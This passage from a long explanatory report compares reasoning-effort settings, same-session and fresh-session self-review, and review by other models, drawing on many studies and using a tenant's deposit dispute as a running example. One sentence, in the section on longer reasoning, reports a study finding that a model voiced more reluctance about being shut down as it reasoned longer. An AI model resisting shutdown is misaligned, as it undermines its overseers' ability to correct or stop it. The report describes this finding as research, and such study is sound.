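On the command-line tasks, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% at its highest setting to 84.3% and cut the cost by 30.5%. All eight models solved more of these tasks than at their highest setting alone, but four cost more to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88.3% more, because the user pays for both attempts whenever the first one fails.

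Some of the gain comes simply from having a second try. To separate this from the rest of the gain, the researchers compared pairs of settings on the software tasks with four recorded attempts per setting. The second attempt was made only if the first had failed. The table shows success rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
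|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

Two tries at the top setting solved the most tasks. Starting at a low setting solved fewer but cost less. This was a good trade for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 3.1 points lower for about 37% less money.

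The method also depends on a perfect check. Sun and colleagues calculated the results from recorded attempts and used each benchmark's own marking to decide when to try again. A task then counts as solved if either attempt solved it, so the success rate can't fall below that of the highest setting. Early self-correction experiments had the same advantage because they used an answer key. Without a key, the check can pass a wrong draft, or reject a right one and replace it with a worse attempt. Asking the model to choose its own effort level from the task description had no consistent advantage over choosing levels at random.

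Advice can rarely be tested as a whole, but parts of it can. A user can redo a sum, open a cited statute or check whether a notice period ends on the stated date. If a check fails because the model reasoned badly, it makes sense to try again at higher effort, but if the model lacked a fact, the user should add it first.

### How longer reasoning can make an answer worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and found several ways in which longer reasoning can go wrong.

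Irrelevant details can distract a model when it reasons for longer. In one task, Claude Opus 4 had to say how many fruits a user with an apple and an orange had, but the prompt also included unrelated statements about probability. The model was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. It would consider the simple answer, then return to the irrelevant numbers.

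A model can apply a complicated solution to a simple question because the question looks familiar. One test question began like the birthday paradox, a puzzle about how likely it is that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often tried to solve the paradox instead.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to replace a sensible assumption with a merely plausible one. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, reasoning longer made it rely less on study hours, which were the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

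On logic puzzles, models that reasoned at length often tested too many possibilities and questioned deductions that were already sound. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more reluctance about being shut down when it reasoned longer, a finding that concerns safety more than accuracy.

These models are now old, and the researchers chose the tasks to expose weaknesses. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Newer models generally do well on standard tests at high settings. All four commercial models that Sun and colleagues tested had their best average scores on mathematics and science at extra-high effort, with one tie, and logical reasoning was among the areas that improved most in the GIM study. But those tests weren't designed around misleading details, so we can't tell from them whether the newer models have overcome that weakness.

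When newer models lose accuracy on standard tests, the losses tend to be small. Wani and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond, or three or four of its 198 questions, when reasoning effort rose from high to max. It gained 2.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam with the same increase in effort.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked how individual answers changed as two open 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, reasoned for longer. They added the word "Wait" when a model was about to finish early, to keep it going, and cut it off at a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words). On competition mathematics, changes from wrong to right were more common at first, but from about 7,000 tokens onwards DeepSeek-R1-32B changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. This shift came at about 2,000 tokens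 on easy problems and about 8,000 on the hardest.

The researchers then read 80 of the cases where a right answer became wrong. In about two-thirds of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it reached the correct answer of 220, wrote that it might have counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198.

The study's exact figures should be treated with caution. The paper describes one fixed response to each of 60 mathematics problems, so each problem should be worth about 1.7 percentage points, yet many of the reported scores aren't multiples of that. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 54.9% at the longest setting, a difference of less than one problem, so the examples of abandoned answers are more informative than the size of the decline.

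The result closest to everyday advice concerns questions with no settled answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of a hospital with one ventilator and two patients with the same clinical profile. A few steps of reasoning can set out the competing principles and lead to a clear position, but many more can make the answer drift between principles without adding information. Bogdan's explanation is that when a reasoner doesn't know how reliable its evidence is, each further consideration may add more noise than knowledge.

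To test this, Bogdan gave seven models unsettled questions under five instructions about reasoning length, ranging from no reasoning to about 15 steps or no limit, and collected 7,875 responses. Telling the models to reason for longer lowered accuracy on these questions by an estimated 17.3 points, with a plausible range of 7.7 to 25.5. There was no such loss on similar questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the medium-sized and larger open models. The two leading commercial models showed only a tendency in the same direction, and the two weakest models showed no effect or the opposite one. Marking answers to unsettled questions takes more judgement than marking sums, so the estimate depends heavily on the scoring rules.

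The available facts often don't settle a question on which someone wants advice. If they don't show whether a tenant left the flat dirty, longer reasoning can't settle it either, and may lead to a confident conclusion that the facts don't support. The answer should include what the outcome depends on and what evidence would decide it.

### Could confusion explain both the length and the errors?

Wrong answers often come with long reasoning, but the length may not be the cause. A confusing question can make a model reason longer and also make it more likely to be wrong. Patel and colleagues found that harder problems led to longer responses from essentially every model, and Pan and colleagues found that reasoning was longest where accuracy was lowest. If confusion is the whole explanation, cutting the reasoning short won't improve accuracy.

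Gema and colleagues' experiments allow a partial test because the researchers measured length in two ways. In one version, they let each model choose how long to reason, collected five responses to every question and ranked them from shortest to longest. This rules out differences between questions, but an attempt that goes wrong early may still run long because of the model's attempts to correct the mistake. In the other version, they requested a particular amount of reasoning, so confusion had less influence on the length.

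Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy on the fruit-counting task whether or not it chose its own reasoning length, which confusion alone can't easily explain. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the same task fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions, but only when the model chose its own length. On the logic puzzles, the decline was also stronger and more consistent when models chose their own length. Confusion therefore probably explains a good part of the largest declines.

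Zhou and colleagues compared forced and natural reasoning of similar length. At 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 48.2% when they forced the length and 47.3% when the model reached it unprompted. They concluded that forcing hadn't caused the decline. But the naturally long attempts may still have been the ones where the model was confused. Adding "Wait" may also prompt the model to doubt a finished answer, much as "Are you sure?" did when Yang and colleagues added it to a revision prompt.

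Bogdan's study gives the strongest evidence that length itself can do harm, because it assigned the length instructions at random. Its main analysis compared responses by assigned length rather than by their actual number of steps, which confusion could affect. The objection that long reasoning only reflects difficulty therefore fails for at least some models on unsettled questions. On most other tasks, unusually long reasoning may simply be a sign of difficulty, but it is still a useful warning. If a model takes much longer than usual over a client's question, the user should check whether the question lacks a fact or contains something misleading.

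### Choosing a setting for the draft and for its review

Medium or high effort is a sensible starting point for a first draft. Low effort did much worse on both Argo-Bench and the physics task, while the benefit of going above high varied by model and task. Wani and colleagues also suggest starting at medium or high, then trying the next setting on a representative set of questions and keeping it only if the gain justifies the cost. For advice, someone who knows the subject would have to judge the answers. With only a few questions, a small gain will be hard to tell from chance.

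A higher setting is the right remedy for only some kinds of difficulty:

| What makes the question difficult | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Calculations, dates or conditions that depend on each other | Raise the effort setting |
| A fact the model may not know, such as a local deadline | Look it up and add the source |
| Missing facts about the client | Ask for them, or request a separate answer for each possibility |
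| Long documents that are mostly irrelevant | Remove what doesn't bear on the question |
| An unclear aim | State what the client wants to achieve |

The tenant's case first requires the location and the local rule. Medium effort should then be enough for a polite letter. A higher setting might be worthwhile if the landlord sent a long list of deductions and the law treated each kind differently.

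None of these studies varied the effort of a model reviewing professional advice, so the evidence for a reviewer's setting has to come from related tasks. Pan and colleagues' test is probably the closest, because the models had to judge two proposals without knowing how either would turn out. More effort made almost no difference in that test. Sun and colleagues' count of checks also suggests that a high-effort reviewer may spend much of its time confirming what is already right.

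It is reasonable to match the reasoning setting to the work the review involves. A reviewer that has to recalculate a tax bill or trace how several contract clauses interact needs at least as much effort as the draft did. A lower setting will probably do if the reviewer only has to confirm that a letter mentions the move-in inventory. In an open-ended critique, more effort might also produce more objections to sound statements, just as it sometimes led models to reject their own correct answers.

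A model that only scores answers, without rewriting them, may not need to be the most powerful one available if the criteria are specific. Patel and colleagues had five models, mostly small and fast ones, score the same answers, using checklists for most of the problems. The resulting rankings were almost identical, but there were no human scores to compare them with, so the graders could have shared the same mistakes. The graders also differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points. Changing a grader's effort setting could shift scores in a similar way, so anyone comparing two drafts should use the same grader at the same setting for both.

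Some users will have to choose between a higher reasoning setting for the draft and a separate review, and a fair comparison gives both the same budget. The case for a review is stronger when it can use information the draft lacked, such as the text of the local law. Without new information, the review is unaided self-correction and, like a longer first attempt, can use only what the model already had.

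## Reviewing the draft in a fresh session

A model might review a draft better if it can't see the conversation that produced the draft, even if it gets no new information. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared from the main experiment on the method.

### How to run the review

In the procedure that *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes, the user finishes the draft, copies only its text into a new session and asks the model to find faults. The user then takes the findings back to the original session, or to another new one, for the revision. It makes sense to switch off any memory feature in the chat service first, because it can bring details of earlier conversations into the new one.

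Song's review prompt asks for five checks: whether the facts are right, whether the text contradicts itself, whether it would work in its intended setting, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether anything important is missing. For each fault, the reviewer gives the location, a description, a severity level and a suggested fix. A version for the tenant's deposit question could read:

"Check the answer below for faults. Look for wrong or unsupported statements, contradictions, advice that doesn't fit the tenant's situation, wording that could mislead, and important omissions. For each fault, quote the passage and explain what is wrong with it. If you find no faults, say so."

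The prompt lets the reviewer report no faults and doesn't mention who wrote the answer.

### Why removing the conversation might help

In a same-session review, the model reads a conversation in which the 30-day deadline is already treated as settled. Such earlier decisions can carry over into later replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that used one method of mapping data, then asked the model to switch to another. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the conversation, but when the reply was included, it copied a setting from the first method and introduced a bug.

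The model also has much less text to read in a fresh session. Song estimates that a working conversation often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while the review needs about 5,000. Models tend to use very long inputs less well. This hardly matters for a single question about a deposit, but it may matter for a contract that a user and a model have discussed for hours.

Finally, nothing in the new session shows that the model wrote the draft. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rated the same code as more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new session. Telling the models that they had written the code made little difference.

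A reviewer in a fresh session is still the same model with the same training. If it learned a wrong deadline in training, it will probably accept that deadline as a reviewer too. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, calculates how such shared errors weaken an approval. If a reviewer approves every right draft and 99% of wrong ones, its approval raises a draft's chance of being right from 50% to only 50.3%. If it approved just half of the wrong drafts, the chance would rise to 67%. Brilliant expects a fresh session to remove some of the errors that the drafter and reviewer share, but does not measure how many.

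### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own reply. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply, which the model then continued. The simplest questions were as easy as one plus one. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the wrong answer, 3, in the user's message but not in its own reply. Harder tests used faulty solutions to multi-step mathematics problems.

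Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's and in 28 of 100 when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models that don't use extended reasoning was 64.5%. This is how much of their success at correcting an error the models lost when the error moved into their own reply, not the share of their own errors that they missed.

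We can't conclude from this experiment that a fresh session would recover all of that loss, because the models received no request to check their replies, and a same-session review includes one. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so an explicit request for a critique may remove much of it without a new session.

Models that reason at length also had little or no blind spot. One DeepSeek reasoning model did slightly better with errors in its own reply on two of the three tests. Since many current models reason before answering, the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to their behavior.

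Models' own errors are harder for them to catch than planted ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Some users may still find that worth starting a new session for.

### Song's experiment and its correction

Song tested the whole procedure on texts with known errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each text, one for each check, for 150 in total. In one script, for example, it credited OpenAI with a software standard that Anthropic had created. The same model reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in total.

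Song scored the reviews with three standard measures. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error. Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines the two, and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a letter contains five planted errors and a reviewer reports four faults, two of which match planted errors. Precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%.

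The table gives the corrected averages in percent. Song calculated F1 for each review before averaging, so the values shown differ slightly from F1 calculated from the other averages.

| Review condition | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
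| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper gave a lower F1 of 24.6% for a single same-session review and concluded that separating the sessions made reviews better. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the fault descriptions in the third run of the same-session review also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these descriptions were the model's unedited output, so the second version leaves that run out. Without it, the fresh session's lead shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.5 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26).

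The first version had also tested significance on the first run alone, and the F1 scores for each run show why that was a problem.

| Review condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Same session, one review | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

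The fresh session ranked first only in the first run. On the same texts, it found 56 of the 150 planted errors in that run, 37 in the next and 29 in the last. Two fresh sessions can therefore differ by more than any two of the four conditions differ on average.

The advantage over a second same-session review does hold across the runs (p = 0.004 after Song adjusted for the number of comparisons). But the prompt for that second review told the model to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so its list may leave out errors that the first review had already found. A user would have both lists, and in the first run the two same-session reviews together found 53 planted errors. Pairs of fresh reviews found between 45 and 64, depending on which runs Song combined. Moving the second review to a fresh session may therefore help less in practice than the F1 scores suggest.

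The conditions also differed in ways unrelated to earlier decisions. The same-session reviewer could see the original request, but the fresh-session reviewer given only the text could not. Many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, while most of the same-session ones were in Korean. Working in English may have helped the model, but the scoring program compared findings with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed correct findings written in English. Song can't say which effect was larger. The records for the remaining runs of these four conditions contain no raw model output either, so Song treats them as unverified.

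Song now concludes only that a fresh session is the better place for a second review. However, a summary page on the site Wizwand still reproduces the first abstract, including its statement that the benefit "comes from context separation itself".

On average, no condition found as many as 30% of the planted errors. The scores are rough, because the scoring program could credit a finding on the right line even if it described a different problem, and it counted real faults that nobody had planted as wrong findings. Still, the text-only fresh reviewer found 48% of the factual errors and 37% of the contradictions, but only 19% of the omissions and 13% of the problems with the intended setting. Missing the last two kinds is a concern for advice, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' medical test. A review that reports no faults is therefore weak evidence that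 advice is complete or suits the client.

### What the reviewer should see

Song's main fresh-session reviewer saw only the text, which is reasonable for a tutorial that readers should be able to follow on its own. But advice has to answer a particular person's question. The draft for the tenant discusses repainting and never mentions cleaning. A reviewer that sees only the draft can't know that the landlord charged for both, so it can't notice that half of the dispute is missing.

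Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much the client's circumstances change a reviewer's verdict. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer common health and finance questions. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Another model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

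A reviewer without a client profile scored the answers about 5 ("safe"). When the reviewer had the profile, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and between 5 and 6 for clients with low vulnerability. The reviewer without the profile was therefore much too lenient for highly vulnerable clients and slightly too cautious for those with low vulnerability. No human experts checked these ratings, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three models in both fields.

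The researchers also included up to five of the client's circumstances in the original question, but this didn't fully close the gap. The reviewer may therefore need more facts than a client would normally volunteer, and the user may have to ask for them.

Context can also change what a reviewer pays attention to. Someone judging answers to "Is coffee good for you?" without knowing who asked can assess little beyond general quality. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) found that evaluators who had such background relied on surface features such as style 5 to 7 percentage points less often. The background was supplied as follow-up questions with answers, a format that would also work for a client's facts.

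Song's results seem to point the other way. The fresh-session reviewer did worse when it saw the original request, with an F1 of 23.8% compared with 28.6%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When Song used three models from other developers as reviewers, withholding the request changed F1 by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points, and Song didn't test those changes for significance. But the requests in these experiments were for a piece of code, a tutorial or a script, and many of the planted errors were visible in the text itself, so the request added little. A client's message contains facts that a reviewer needs to find some of the faults in a draft.

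The reviewer should get the client's question and facts along with the draft, but not the drafting conversation, which also contains the model's earlier assumptions. If the model wrote early on that a tenant was "clearly owed the full deposit", a reviewer who reads this may start from the same conclusion.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can do without most of its own earlier replies. They compared answers to the next message in real conversations with and without parts of the history. Replacing each of the model's replies with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text. Quality fell modestly when they kept only the user's messages, and substantially when they deleted the whole history. They tested replies to users rather than reviews, but the results support keeping the client's messages and leaving out the model's replies.

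A record of how the draft came about can also make a reviewer too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared reviewers that saw different amounts of detail about how someone had done a piece of work. More detail raised the rate of false rejections, in which a reviewer judges correct work to be wrong, by 21 percentage points, though the effect varied by model and the Claude Opus reviewers showed no such rise. More detail didn't reduce the share of errors the reviewers caught, but those errors were easy to spot, since each broke a single criterion and the evidence against the work was always in view. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a persuasive record would hide a subtler error.

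In the tenant's case, a good review request would contain the tenant's original message, any later answers about the flat or the lease, and the draft. It would leave out the model's other replies and the user's opinion of the draft. If the facts are scattered over many messages, the user can copy the relevant ones or write a plain list. A summary written by the drafting model is riskier because it may present an assumption as a fact, so the user should check it against the tenant's words.

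### Using a new session for each draft

When a user pastes several drafts into the same reviewing session one after another, earlier reviews can affect later ones. One claim is that a model that has just corrected its own work judges other work more leniently. This claim appears to come from an August 2026 paper, but the paper's experiment was a little different.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open models to judge 465 mathematics solutions that people had verified as correct, so any error a model reported was a false rejection. Before each solution, the researchers inserted a finished exchange in which the same model had checked a different solution, one it hadn't written, and then responded to a request to repair it. Two of the three models had found nothing wrong in more than 85% of these earlier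 checks.

In all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, the earlier check lowered false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length. To see whether the models had become better judges or only more lenient, the researchers also tested them on 929 wrong solutions. With the main wording, the share of errors the models caught was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points lower than with no earlier exchange. The researchers found no clear improvement in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

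More leniency helped here because the models were too strict. With no earlier exchange to read, they rejected between 18.5% and 69.1% of the correct solutions. The researchers read 50 of one model's false rejections and judged 41 to be simply wrong. Reviewers that already miss most errors, like those in Song's experiment, could do worse if they became more lenient.

The effect is probably small for models that reason. With reasoning on, two of the models rejected only about 6% of correct solutions at the start, and the earlier check lowered that by just over one percentage point. The effect may also not occur in every model. The researchers left two Gemma models out of the main analysis because their verdicts barely changed when the instructions did, and false rejections rose slightly for one of them. Still, starting a new session for each draft takes very little effort, and it ensures that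 differences between two reviews don't come from what the reviewer read beforehand.

### Returning the findings

The original session is usually a good place to revise the draft, even though it's a doubtful place to review it. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) tested how well models carry a requested change through every part of a document that depends on it. GPT-5.4-mini completed 90.7% of the changes when given only the final document, 92.7% with only the conversation and 93.0% with both. For Qwen3.5-122B, the figures were 81.7%, 86.7% and 90.3%. It therefore makes sense to paste the current draft into the original session with the findings, even though the draft is already there. If the conversation contains a mistaken assumption that keeps returning, a new session with the client's facts, the draft and the findings is safer.

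The user should sort the reviewer's findings before the model acts on them. In Song's experiment, about two-thirds of the text-only fresh reviewer's findings didn't match a planted error. Some of those may have been real faults, but a model that acts on all of them could easily remove sound advice. The tenant can easily confirm the missing cleaning charge from the original message, but should check the local rules before changing the letter in response to an objection that repainting counts as damage.

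How the user labels the findings may matter too. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when an argument against their answer was labeled as their own earlier reasoning. A user can avoid that extra pressure by presenting the findings as unverified comments, without naming a source. The user can also ask the model to check each comment against the client's facts, revise only where the comment is right, and give a reason for every comment it rejects.

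## Choosing the model that reviews

A fresh session removes the drafting conversation, but the same model still has the same training. A user can change that by pasting the draft into another model, either one of similar strength from another developer or a weaker, cheaper one. Experiments support using a strong model from another developer and give little reason to use a weak one. It is much less clear whether the outside model helps because it is different or because it is a better reviewer.

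### Self-preference and shared errors

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than other judges do. Song cites a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognise and favour their own writing. Self-preference matters most when a model scores or ranks answers, for example when a user asks it to choose between its own draft and another model's.

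Judges don't always favour models from their own developer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of a system that maintains documentation, kept a judge from the writing model's developer out of its main results and tested it separately. Of 1,121 statements, that judge marked 279 as correct and 164 as incorrect, compared with 245 and 57 for a panel of outside judges. It gave more verdicts of both kinds, not just more favourable ones.

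The reviewing model can also share the drafting model's errors. A model that learned a wrong deadline in training can accept it in the tenant's draft even if it has no preference for its own writing, so hiding who wrote the draft won't help. Switching to another model will help only if that model didn't learn the same wrong deadline.

### How different other models are

Researchers measure shared errors with a correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models.

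A standard formula converts these figures into a number of independent opinions:

independent opinions = number of answers ÷ (1 + (number of answers − 1) × correlation)

Two answers from the same model are worth 2 ÷ 1.91, or 1.05, independent opinions, and two from different models are worth 1.26. Even 30 answers from different models are worth only 1.65. The formula applies to averaging estimates, so it is only a rough guide to reviewing. Still, it explains why adding models can help so little.

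Larger models show the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models, which a user would want as reviewers, had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

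Agreement between two models is weak evidence that a statement is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, the measured confidence of both tended to be high.

Much of this similarity may arise because some questions are hard for most models. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) examined 27,842 test questions. A typical pair of models had an agreement score of 0.50, but after adjusting for each question's difficulty, the remaining correlation was about zero. A newer test of ten models did find a small remaining link between models from different developers. Zinner also found that most models that failed together came from different developers, so choosing a reviewer from another developer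 doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

The tenant is in a similar position whether the models share a false belief or the question is hard. If two models have got the deadline wrong, a third probably will too, and the tenant would do better to look it up.

### Why catching more errors didn't produce more right answers

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tested all three choices on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer then saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Flash-Lite revised its solution once.

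The reviewers were Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. All three reviewed the same 100 solutions, so differences in the first drafts couldn't affect the comparison.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
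| Flash-Lite (same model) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b (another family) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (weak) | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. The 6-point gain from self-review wasn't, and neither was the difference between the two final scores.

Self-review caught the most errors but corrected fewer of them, because a rejection doesn't supply the right answer. The solver still has to change its answer and find a better one. When Flash-Lite rejected its own wrong answers, 9 became right, 9 stayed the same and 23 turned into different wrong answers. The recovery rate is therefore a product of two shares:

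recovery rate = share of wrong answers rejected × share of those that the revision corrects

For self-review, that is 85% × 22%, or about 19%. For gpt-oss-20b, it is 56% × 44%, or 25%.

Some of Flash-Lite's critiques were wrong. In one, it wrote that 17 sets of three points wouldn't always produce 17 different circles, and the solver changed its correct answer from 17 to 7. The extra wrong answers that self-review caught may also have been on harder problems, which Flash-Lite couldn't solve even after a warning.

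Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision, the share of the answers it rejects that are wrong, should count for more than its detection rate. Precision was 96% for gpt-oss-20b and 69% for self-review. But high precision isn't enough. Llama's was 100%, since both answers it rejected were wrong, yet it improved nothing. And gpt-oss-20b still accepted 21 of the 48 wrong answers.

How precise the reviewer must be depends on how its findings are used. An automatic loop acts on every false objection, so it needs a precise reviewer. A lawyer who checks each finding before changing a contract can tolerate more false objections in return for catching more real faults, if there is time to check them all.

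### When a solver ignores bad criticism

Self-review wrongly rejected 18 right answers. Flash-Lite kept its answer in 15 of those cases despite the critique and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. Counting only those three makes self-review look safer than it was.

The low harm rate therefore came mostly from the solver's tendency to keep its answers. If Flash-Lite had followed all 18 false rejections and each answer had become wrong, the final score would have been 43, well below the 52 it scored without review. The same reviewer could cause much more harm with a solver that accepts more of its criticism, or with a user who tells the model to make every suggested change. Anyone testing a reviewer should count how many right statements it rejects as well as how many the revision makes wrong.

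A model may also fail to revise its answer after good criticism. Tanveer describes an experiment by Chih-Hsuan Yang and colleagues on 4,181 mathematics problems, in which a dedicated reviewer had a precision of 0.861, compared with 0.644 for models that discussed their answers as peers. The team with the dedicated reviewer still did worse, because the reviewer's critiques were less likely to change the final answer.

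Tanveer's results come from one solver on one kind of problem. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some objections may have concerned steps that the shortened text left out. A usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances, so its true detection rate may be higher than 56%. Flash-Lite is a small model, and a leading model might review its own work better. gpt-oss-20b differs from Flash-Lite in both family and ability, so the experiment can't show which difference produced the gain.

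### One review from each of two models

Song had the same difficulty with the 30 Korean texts with 150 planted errors from the earlier fresh-session experiment. Song added GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash as outside reviewers alongside the original model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each reviewed the texts with and without the original request, for a total of ten review conditions and 900 sessions.

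No single outside review was significantly better than a same-model review in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1 (which combines precision with the share of errors found), at 32.3% compared with 28.6% for the same-model review.

Pairs of reviews showed a clearer difference. The last two rows cover 29 of the texts, because one GPT-5.4 session failed.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
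|---|---|
| Same model twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Same model and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Same model and GPT-5.4, on the same 29 texts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14 points more than two same-model reviews, with a plausible range of 6.7 to 22.0. It found 4.1 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, but the plausible range of −2.1 to 10.3 includes zero. The mixed pair may have done better because the two models overlook different errors, or because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer than the model it replaced. Separating these explanations would require drafts from several models, with each model reviewing its own drafts and the others'.

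The models seem to overlook many of the same errors. The same-model review found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their chances of finding each error had been independent, they would have found about 96 together instead of 85. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total by only 1.3 points.

The 56.7% figure also comes from the run where the same-model reviewer did best. Across other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%, and same-model pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. The language mismatch in the scoring may also have hidden some of the same-model reviewer's correct findings, which would exaggerate the advantage of mixed pairs.

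Song checked the result on an older public dataset of 649 faulty answers from two models. A mixed pair found only 0.5 points more than two same-model reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes a large general benefit from mixing models less likely, but it doesn't refute the main result, because the task was to say whether an answer contained an error, which is simpler than listing faults.

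### Which texts suit an outside reviewer

The type of text made a large difference in Song's experiment. On code, the same model in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 42.1% to 24.5%, and every outside condition beat every same-model one. Written advice is probably closer to a tutorial than to code, but Song had only ten texts of each type and didn't test these differences for significance.

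A smaller test used 12 news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already examined. Over three reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the 43 known errors and the same model found 55.8%. Precision was below 16% for every reviewer, so most of their findings matched no known error. Someone reviewing advice this way would have many findings to sort through.

Outside reviewers also raise false objections. By Song's rough count, 9.4% of their incorrect findings came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of those wrongly claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. A legal reviewer could likewise wrongly claim that a recent statute doesn't exist if its training data ended before the law passed. Severity labels did little to separate correct findings from incorrect ones. Outside reviewers rated 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their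 incorrect ones.

### When the reviewer is cheaper

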